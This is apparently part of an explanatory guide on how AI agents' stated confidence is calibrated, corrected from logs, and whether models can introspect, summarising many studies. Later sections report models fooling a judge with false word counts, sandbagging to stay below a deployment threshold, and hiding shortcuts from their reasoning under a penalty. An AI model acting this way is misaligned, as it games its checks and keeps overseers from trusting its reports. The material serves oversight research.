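| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
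| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three environments, step number and length predicted success at least as well as the trained agent did. But the agent had also learned something that those two measures didn't explain. After Hathidara statistically removed the part of its confidence that they did explain, the AUROC was still 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. The WebShop figures are uncertain because they depend on about 20 successful steps.

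The form of the reward made little difference to AUROC. On WebShop, AUROC was between 0.820 and 0.882 for six kinds of reward, including one based on absolute error, which encourages exaggerated forecasts. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so this doesn't show that all six produced equally well-calibrated probabilities.

Recorded data with one attempt per game can't show whether an agent distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara therefore calculated AUROC in four ways for the live agent. The table gives the ALFWorld results, with the range across the four versions of training.

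| Comparison | Which steps it compares | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks | The same steps, but with each task's average confidence in place of individual forecasts | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within a task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
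| Within a task, matched by depth | The same, but only at the same step number | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The top three rows cover only the first three steps of each attempt, where the step number predicts nothing. The last row covers all steps.

The pooled score improved in all four versions, and each increase was statistically significant. Most of the gain seems to come from recognising hard tasks earlier. At the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent gave exactly 50% at this step on every task when it always chose its most likely output. The between-task score also rose in every version, but only one of these increases was statistically significant.

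Training did not clearly improve the agent's ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. But only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Calibration appeared to improve much more. Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Most of this improvement came from the agent learning to expect failure. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. If the agent had always given the average success rate for a step as its confidence, its ECE would have been near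 zero and its Brier score also between 0.044 and 0.054.

The first three steps give better evidence of a real gain. Among the 10% of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training the agent only to state its confidence in the right format didn't produce this gain. The agent also completed about as many tasks as before, so it hadn't become more predictable by failing more often.

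The live results in the other environments are less clear. On TextWorld, the agent got better at distinguishing attempts at the same task in the first few steps, but Hathidara couldn't separate the effect of the calibration reward from the effect of stating a confidence more consistently. On WebShop, the agent succeeded in less than 2% of attempts, too few to judge. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, showed a small gain on ALFWorld that could be due to chance. Each version of live training ran only once, and all used models from 2024.

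On ALFWorld, the agent learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would probably fail, but the test didn't show the same improvement for individual attempts. The agent learned this through changes to its weights, so the study doesn't show that an agent would learn the same from reading a log of its results.

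## Whether a record of past results improves calibration

Most operators can't easily retrain a model as Hathidara did, but they can keep a log of what the agent predicted and what happened. The model could read this log before its next forecast, or ordinary software could use it to correct the number the model gives.

### Nine contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested the first of these uses. They began by asking models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

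In the next experiment, each model acted as a contractor and received nine offers in sequence, each to write one Python function. For every offer, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct function and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The earlier offers, estimates, decisions, code and results stayed in the context, along with the running profit. The instructions included a reminder to keep past results in mind and a warning that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence.

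Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. They drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed to fill all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. This design leaves out tasks that only some models could solve, which are probably harder to predict, so the test may overstate how well the models would discriminate between solvable and unsolvable tasks in ordinary work.

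By the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat but accepted far fewer contracts, about half of those offered from the fifth onward, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

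Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting any better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. If *a* is the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and *b* the share of unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

½ (a − b)

Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 80% of the unsolvable ones, earning 7.5 cents per contract. If it then raises its confidence threshold for accepting, it might accept 65% and 35% and earn 15 cents. It could do this while ranking the contracts in the same order. For most models, AUROC improved only slightly over the nine contracts, and for several smaller ones it got worse.

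Each model's decisions closely followed its stated confidence, accepting contracts above some threshold and declining the rest. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a contract is worth taking if the chance of success is above 50%, but all the models required higher confidence than that, so a modest drop in confidence made them decline many more offers. In Sonnet 3.5, this caution roughly offset the remaining overconfidence. Its decisions became sensible, but its percentages stayed too high, which matters only if an operator relies on them.

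The models' records also lacked results for the contracts they declined, so a model that had become too cautious would get no evidence of its mistake. An office would have the same problem if its staff took over every job the agent rated as risky.

Nine contracts is a short record, but a simple program could have learned the average success rate from it. A model that accepted the first eight would have succeeded on about four, and TEPA's formula for memory entries would then give (4 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 50%. The models may have been at a disadvantage, because Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning to stop them from solving each task before giving an estimate. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

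### Reading fifty scored forecasts

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a longer record and included a score for every forecast. The model first plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. It answers each question and states its confidence *c*. With four options, its score is

- 30 × log₂(4c) if the answer is right
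- 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if the answer is wrong

Claiming 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Claiming 90% scores +55 if the answer is right and −87 if it is wrong, while claiming 99% scores +60 or −187. Raising a claim from 90% to 99% therefore adds little to the score for a right answer but greatly increases the penalty for a wrong one.

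Software then writes out each round of the game with the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer, the score, running totals and a label. The label reads "overconfident" if the model's average confidence so far exceeds its accuracy by more than five percentage points. This text goes before every new question, and the instruction "Let's think step by step" goes after it.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with four models on general academic questions, trivia and grade-school mathematics. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.130. They also tested the method's two parts separately.

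| What the model received | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| The record of the game | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| The instruction to think step by step | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The record accounts for a small part of the improvement. Most of it came from step-by-step reasoning, which lowered ECE largely by making more answers correct. Llama-3.1-8B shows this most clearly. When it had to answer the mathematics problems immediately, it got 12.8% right with an ECE of 0.833, which implies an average confidence of about 96%. With both step-by-step reasoning and the record, it got 82.2% right, so high confidence was much closer to its actual accuracy. With only the record, its accuracy was 11.8% and its ECE 0.770, which implies that its average confidence was still about 89% after it had read 50 rounds of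 its own mistakes.

The record also had mixed effects on discrimination. Without step-by-step reasoning, it raised AUROC for the two most overconfident models, Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.565 to 0.606) and Gemma-3-27B (from 0.558 to 0.651). It lowered AUROC for o3-mini (from 0.720 to 0.684) and gpt-oss-20B (from 0.721 to 0.692).

A longer record didn't help. In tests with two of the models, ten rounds worked about as well as fifty, and Llama's calibration on the academic questions was worse with a hundred rounds (an ECE of 0.382) than with fifty (0.329).

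The scoring rule made little difference either. Fang and colleagues tried a second rule that awards c − ¼ for a right answer and deducts the same amount for a wrong one. They call it strictly proper, but it encourages exaggeration, as scoring by absolute error does. Even so, average ECE was only 0.011 worse under this rule. The models were probably responding to the visible pattern of right and wrong answers, or to the label, rather than working out how to score well.

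The study by Fang and colleagues doesn't show whether reading the record works better than a correction that software calculates from it. They left out software corrections on the grounds that these need access to the model's internals or questions with known answers. But their game uses 50 questions with known answers, and software can correct a stated percentage without that access. The study also used single questions, with no tools or long runs.

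### Seeing one's own earlier answer

A log that contains the agent's past answers may raise its confidence as well as lower it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, isolated this effect with questions about the latitude of cities. The model chose between two options, then could change its answer. In half the tests it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, after correcting those probabilities to match its accuracy.

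Showing the main model, Gemma 3 12B, its own earlier answer raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their earlier answers when these were visible.

In a separate test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases and its real answer in 8.8%, so it wasn't simply copying. The bias also depended on the answer's stated source. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, it changed that answer about as often as a hidden one (33.2% and 31.3%).

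Criticism had the opposite effect. In some tests the prompt included advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times as much as this rule requires, averaged over all levels of advice. Its response to advice that agreed with it was close to correct.

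An agent's log can contain both its own past conclusions and reports that it was wrong. If these results carry over, reading the conclusions would make the agent too sure and reading the reports too doubtful, so its confidence would depend on which the harness loaded. Attributing old conclusions to "a previous agent" might reduce this overconfidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested only short exchanges with older models, so this would need testing on real logs.

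### Confidence during a long run

During a run, an agent's context fills with its own decisions. In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, models tried to fix faults in real software projects, with up to 70 tool calls for each of 499 tasks. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. All ten models tested were overconfident (versions with and without reasoning were counted separately).

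All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. When a run ended early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward, so each average covers every task and the increase can't come from easy tasks dropping out. The models soon became confident on tasks they would solve, and AUROC rose. Then they slowly became confident on tasks they would fail as well, and it fell below its starting point. Several improved again when the harness asked for a final estimate after they had submitted their work.

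OpenAI's models behaved differently. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one that became much less overconfident. AUROC rose during the run for all the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. In general, the models that used reasoning were no better at calibration or discrimination than the others.

Two studies from 2026 also found overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues report that some agents that succeeded on 22% of programming tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on shopping, household and website tasks, and all five were overconfident. Neither study gave agents the results of earlier tasks, so they can't show whether newer models learn more from such a record.

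Matsnev compared a version in which the agent's earlier confidence scores and the reasons for them stayed in its history with one in which the harness removed them. For GPT-5.1, with the scores from each run combined into one, keeping the earlier scores and reasons raised ECE on the shopping tasks (from 0.17 to 0.32) and the household tasks (0.38 to 0.44) but lowered it on the website tasks (0.36 to 0.23). Each test had 100 tasks with one run per task, so these results are not clear evidence of harm or benefit.

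A survey by Oh and colleagues, which Matsnev quotes, claims more broadly that an agent's stated confidence becomes more inflated as its context grows. The Sonnet models fit this claim, but GPT-4o doesn't, and neither does Claude Opus 4.5 in Kaddour and colleagues' study, though there a second copy of the model judged the work from outside the run. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that using an outside judge could matter, but the two studies also used different models and instructions. For now, operators should measure how their particular agent's confidence changes over a run.

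### Correcting the number with software

Software can also correct the agent's forecasts without the model reading anything. Suppose the export agent has said "90%" before 40 jobs and succeeded on 22 of them. The software must estimate *p*, the agent's long-run success rate when it says 90%.

With a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, *s* successes and *f* failures give *p* a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. Its average is

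(s + 1) / (s + f + 2) = 23 / 42 ≈ 55%

The prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the log. This can shift the estimate noticeably after three jobs but hardly at all after 40, where the raw success rate is also 55%. When the agent outputs 90% confidence, the software now reports 55%.

The 95% interval for *p* runs from 40% to 69%, so 90% is almost certainly too high. But the log is too short to tell whether the right figure is 45% or 65%. With 220 successes in 400 jobs, the interval would shrink to about 50% to 60%.

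Even the wide interval can be enough to decide whether to use the agent. Suppose a failed export costs the firm $200 and having a clerk do the job costs $60. At a 90% chance of success, the agent's expected loss is $20, so the firm should use it. At 55%, the expected loss is about $90, so the clerk is cheaper. The clerk is still slightly cheaper at the top of the interval, where the expected loss is just over $60.

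The correction stops working if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose 20 of the 40 jobs were routine exports, of which 18 succeeded, and 20 were month-end exports, of which 4 succeeded. The agent estimated a 90% chance of success every time. The corrected figure of 55% is about right for an even mix of the two, but far too low for a week of routine exports and far too high for the last day of the month.

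Keeping a separate count for each type of job solves this problem at the cost of wider intervals.

| Type of job | Successes | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40–69% |
| Routine | 18 of 20 | 86% | 70–97% |
| Month-end | 4 of 20 | 23% | 8–42% |

Separate counts for each type of job also give the operator a reason to expect one job to fail and another to succeed, which the agent's forecasts did not do because the agent gave the same number for both. Somebody has to choose types that differ in how often they fail, and they can't divide the log too finely. If the software also split the jobs by day of the week and by database table, most of its counts would be close to zero.

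The firm needs a new count when it changes models. If the new model succeeds on 85% of the jobs it gives a 90% chance, the old correction turns a nearly accurate forecast into one that is 30 points too low. Changing the instructions or fixing a fault can have a similar effect. If all 18 failures came from the missing time-zone conversion and somebody has fixed it, the old results are of little use for predicting the next job.

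The same problem arises if the model also reads the log. It may start giving 70% forecasts for jobs it used to rate at 90%, and the count for 90% forecasts would then no longer apply to those jobs. An operator who wants to combine the two methods should first decide what the model will read, then collect new forecasts and calculate the correction from them.

When past results match the new tasks, this kind of correction works well on the average, as it did for GPT-5.2-Codex in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. Matsnev likewise concludes that agents' scores can be useful for ranking tasks but should not be treated as probabilities until software has recalibrated them.

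### Training on the results

Training takes the most resources of any use of a log, but it also has the best evidence of improving discrimination. Hathidara's agent mostly learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found one reason why such training can correct a model's average confidence but improve little else. Before training, the models they examined gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model outputs, so a model that almost never outputs 20% gets little chance to learn when 20% would be right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration, its ECE fell but its AUROC stayed flat.

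To address this, they add a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and software gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 10 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.6 for those and 0.1 for the other 40. The model then trains on an equal number of examples for each target value, so it practises using the whole confidence scale.

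On mathematics, the subject of the training, AUROC was 0.72 for the original model, 0.82 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.86 with the extra stage. On other subjects it rose less, from 0.66 to 0.69 and 0.71. The gain from reinforcement learning alone is hard to reconcile with the flat AUROC during training, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The model also gave its confidence after working out an answer, which is easier than predicting the result of a job it hasn't started. The method needs 50 attempts at each job, but a firm's log normally has only one.

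### The average and the individual task

The table compares ways of using a record of past results. The models and tasks differ between rows, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Use of past results | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads 50 scored forecasts and answers at once | 0.31 to 0.28 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| The model reads them and reasons, compared with reasoning alone | 0.17 to 0.13 | 0.69 to 0.68 |
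| Software corrects the stated number | 0.42 to 0.01 | Cannot add information |
| Training on household tasks | 0.42 to 0.05–0.12 | 0.69 to 0.74–0.79 in the first three steps |
| Training on mathematics, with the extra stage | 0.34 to 0.09 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

A record of past results can correct an agent's average confidence, since this only requires counting successes. A program does this more dependably than a model that reads the same log. Reading the log has seldom helped an agent predict which task will fail. A list of forecasts and results doesn't show what the failures had in common, and the models in the contracts experiment gained little even though they had the full text of every task they had failed.

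For the export job, an operator would therefore do well to let the software handle the agent's "90%" and focus on recording facts about each job that might predict failure, such as whether it ran at the end of the month or on the night the clocks changed. If one of those facts separates the failures from the successes, the count will show it after a few dozen jobs, whatever confidence the agent states.

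## Telling self-knowledge from confident self-description

An operator's count of failures will sometimes agree with an agent's notes about itself. Suppose the count shows that the export agent fails mainly on jobs that need a time-zone conversion, and the memory store already contains the sentence "I tend to miss time zones". The operator's trust in the agent's next note about itself, before it is checked against any count, should depend on how the agent arrived at this one.

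### Four ways to arrive at an accurate sentence

The agent might have *access to its internal states*. As a model processes text, it computes *activations*, long lists of numbers that represent what it has read and what it may write next. If the agent could use these to report that it had been unsure about a date, its report would contain information that nobody could get from the transcript. Researchers call this introspection, or privileged access.

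The agent might instead have *inferred* the sentence from its log, by finding that most of its failures came from a missed conversion. Any competent reader of the log could make the same inference.

It might also be relying on general knowledge. Programmers often get time zones wrong and write about it in the kind of text that models train on. A model that had never exported anything could produce the sentence and have a fair chance of being right.

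Or the model might be imitating a style. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training data include demonstrations of introspection, so a model can learn to sound introspective without examining anything.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar sentence, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model has received many corrections on such problems, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, so the sentence is probably not introspective even if it is true. It could be introspective if the model has received no such corrections.

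### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by comparing how well a model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it. In a typical question, they gave the model an unfinished sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the response it would write. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Software then checked the answer by giving the model the unfinished sentence in a separate session.

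Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They tested the models on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
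|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. They had partly followed the change, although nobody had told GPT-4o what had changed.

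The advantage disappeared when the question was whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer, which is much closer to an entry in an error log. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by internally working out the next word or two and then identifying the property. If so, the method would be of little use for predicting an export job with dozens of steps.

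Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o may differ in many ways besides access to Llama's internal states. Llama's training data may have given it habits that are hard for GPT-4o to learn. A fairer comparison would use a near-copy of Llama, which would share most of its habits but have no access to its activations.

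Their study used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured its preference in two ways. The *direct* measure, D, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The *prompted* measure, M, comes from its answer to a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If model A can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of any other model B, however similar:

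correlation(M_A, D_A) > correlation(M_A, D_B)

The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, whether measured by their answers or by the probabilities they assigned. However, the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they did not match its own probabilities significantly better than those of a near-copy. A second experiment, on predicting words, also found no evidence of privileged access.

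These results don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models showed little self-knowledge until they were trained for it, because Song and colleagues did no such training. Their closest near-copies were also small, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. And a model could reasonably judge which sentence is better English without consulting its own probabilities. Still, nobody has shown that Llama would have beaten a near-copy of itself in the 2024 experiment.

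### Inserting a concept into the activations

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested the link between a model's internal states and its self-reports by changing the states. In one experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a control text to get a pattern that represents "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting.

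The model reported the thought before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, did this about 20% of the time when Lindsey inserted the pattern at a suitable layer and strength. Some other models did so less often.

Such answers need careful grading because an inserted concept can make a model write a related word without recognising anything. For example, a model asked what it is thinking about might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that concept was inserted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, therefore gives no credit if the model names the right word but denies detecting an injected thought.

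In another experiment, Lindsey placed an unrelated word, "bread", in the model's reply and then asked whether the word was intentional. Opus 4.1 normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to write the word. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

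Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails and that the test conditions are unnatural. Even a successful report may contain invented detail. For instance, Opus 4.1 described one inserted concept as "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

An agent's notes are a poor place to look for this ability. The harness saves text and discards the activations when the session ends. If the same model rereads the complete transcript, it computes much the same activations again, but it can't recover them from a three-line note. So if a model has only its notes when it writes about last month's exports, what it writes is at best an inference from them.

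Researchers disagree about how much these experiments prove. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues and by Anthropic as demonstrating privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which also considers the study by Song and colleagues, calls the results mixed.

### Training a model to answer questions about itself

The most recent evidence favours some kind of privileged access. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment that added a third role, the *observer*, to the usual user and assistant roles in Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it. In training, the researchers compared the observer's answers with what the assistant actually did. For example, the observer might have to predict a response before the assistant wrote it, or work out from a finished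 response that hidden instructions had told the assistant to talk like a pirate.

The researchers then tested the observer on kinds of misconduct absent from its training, including giving in to a user's opinion, lying under pressure, cheating on programming tests and falsely claiming to have run code. The table shows how well each method distinguished responses with the misconduct from those without it.

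| Who judges the assistant's response | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| The assistant, after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| The assistant, after training on questions about itself | 0.877 |
| The observer | 0.907 |
| Two larger outside models, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

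The last two rows repeat Binder and colleagues' comparison and show a wider gap. But the outside models trained on the observer's data did much worse than an outside model without that training, which suggests they were weak baselines. The observer's lead over the model without that training, 0.907 to 0.828, is a safer measure of its advantage, though it also includes the effect of the observer's own training.

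These scores come from the probabilities the observer assigned to "yes" and "no". When it instead reasoned first and then stated a percentage, it scored 0.823, about the same as an outside model, GLM-5.3, which scored 0.822. This second comparison is closer to an error log, because a memory store contains what the agent wrote.

The paper also leaves open whether the observer reads internal states or has just learned a good model of how the assistant behaves. It covers one assistant and some small tests, including one with only 40 cases. It also cites a 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues in which models trained to predict themselves did not always do this better than other models did.

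### Getting models to confess

An agent's description of its own work may also omit mistakes the agent can identify. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to disclose them. After GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it is prompted to write a *confession* that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives a further reward for the admission.

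In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how common violations were. The model concealed or overlooked a tenth of its violations if it broke instructions in 44% of responses, and half if it broke them in 8.8%.

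A second experiment measured the confession rate for violations alone. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge that graded both the answers and the confessions was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. Yet its confessions became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly 100% of its violations.

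*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the chances of reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick is then more likely to earn the reward for the answer. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but a true one can point to the trick in the code, so it should convince the judge more often and earn more reward.

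This argument works best when the model has something specific to admit. If a confession claims that the answer followed every instruction, it is as hard to check as the answer, so a judge that missed a violation in the answer may also accept that false claim.

OpenAI found that almost all missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but it limits what confessions can add to an error log, since an export agent that doesn't know it used the wrong dates can't report the error.

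Models may also admit an action more readily than they give the reason for it. Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training and found that it had become more likely to admit misconduct in most tests. It seemed to get worse at confessing in a test of *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on purpose. According to the test's instructions, the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

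Some of this honesty carries over across subjects. According to *Split Personality Training*, researchers found that models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden objectives.

### When a penalty reaches the record

Confessions depend on keeping the reward for honesty separate from the reward for the work. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts at Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

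Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further details. The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them.

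Together these figures show how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the typical features track shortcuts exactly, and the model starts with 100 shortcuts and mentions 89 of them. By the end there are 126, and it mentions 80. Counting only the mentions would show a fall of about 10%, when shortcuts had risen by 26%.

An operator could create the same problem with an error log. In a hypothetical case, one version of the export agent makes 10 errors in a month and logs 9, while another makes 14 and logs 5. If the firm keeps the version with fewer logged errors, it chooses the one that makes more errors and records a smaller share of them. Even without training, a firm that tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one that produces the fewest logged errors is also selecting for failure to log them. Google's result comes from a single small training run, so it doesn't show how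 strong this effect would be in an office, but the incentive is of the same kind.

The remedy is to judge the work by evidence the agent doesn't write, such as the row check, and to judge the log separately for accuracy. Rewarding the agent for every error it records would also be a mistake, because it could invent errors to earn the reward. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* likewise recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

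### Three tests for a self-description

An operator who wants to know where "I tend to miss time zones" came from can adapt three tests from these experiments.

1. Does the description predict later failures better than the base rate? Binder and colleagues compared self-predictions with a program that always gave the most common answer.
2. Does the description change when the agent receives another agent's log? Lindsey requires a self-report to be *grounded*, meaning that it would have been different if the thing described had been different. Nakayashiki's lessons from runs with reversed outcomes apply the same idea to memory.
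3. Does a different model that reads the same log do as well? This is the comparison made by Binder and colleagues, and by Song and colleagues with near-copies. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses a version in which a model writes a sentence and judges whether its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Other models judge the same sentence from the same text.

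The four explanations predict different results.

| Source of the description | Beats the base rate? | Changes with the log? | Does another reader do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internal states | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Inference from the log | Yes, if the log is representative | Yes | Yes |
| General knowledge of language models | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Imitation of a style | No, except by luck | No | Yes, since neither does well |

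For the first test, the operator has to keep the description away from the agent that does the new jobs, because reading it can change the agent's behaviour. An agent that reads "I tend to miss time zones" may convert its dates properly, and the note would then fail the test because it had helped the agent avoid the error. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat an accurate self-description as a match between what a model writes about itself and what it does, and developers can improve that match by changing either one.

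The numbers in this example are invented. The export agent's old log shows that 20% of its jobs failed. The failure rate was 50% for jobs that needed a time-zone conversion and 10% for the others. The operator uses these rates to set two forecasts for the next 100 jobs. The *base-rate* forecast gives every job a 20% chance of failure. The forecast based on the note gives a 50% chance to the 25 jobs that need a conversion and 10% to the other 75.

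The agent then does the jobs without the note. Twenty fail, including 12 of the 25 that needed a conversion and 8 of the other 75. The Brier score of the base-rate forecast is

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.160

For the forecast based on the note, the 25 jobs with a conversion each add 0.5², the 8 other failures each add 0.9², and the 67 other successes each add 0.1²:

(25 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.81 + 67 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.134

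The second score is lower, so the note passes. This is unlikely to be luck. If conversions had nothing to do with failure, we would expect about 5 of the 25 jobs to fail, and 12 or more would fail only about once in 5,000 repetitions. With ten new jobs instead of 100, the note could easily have passed or failed by chance.

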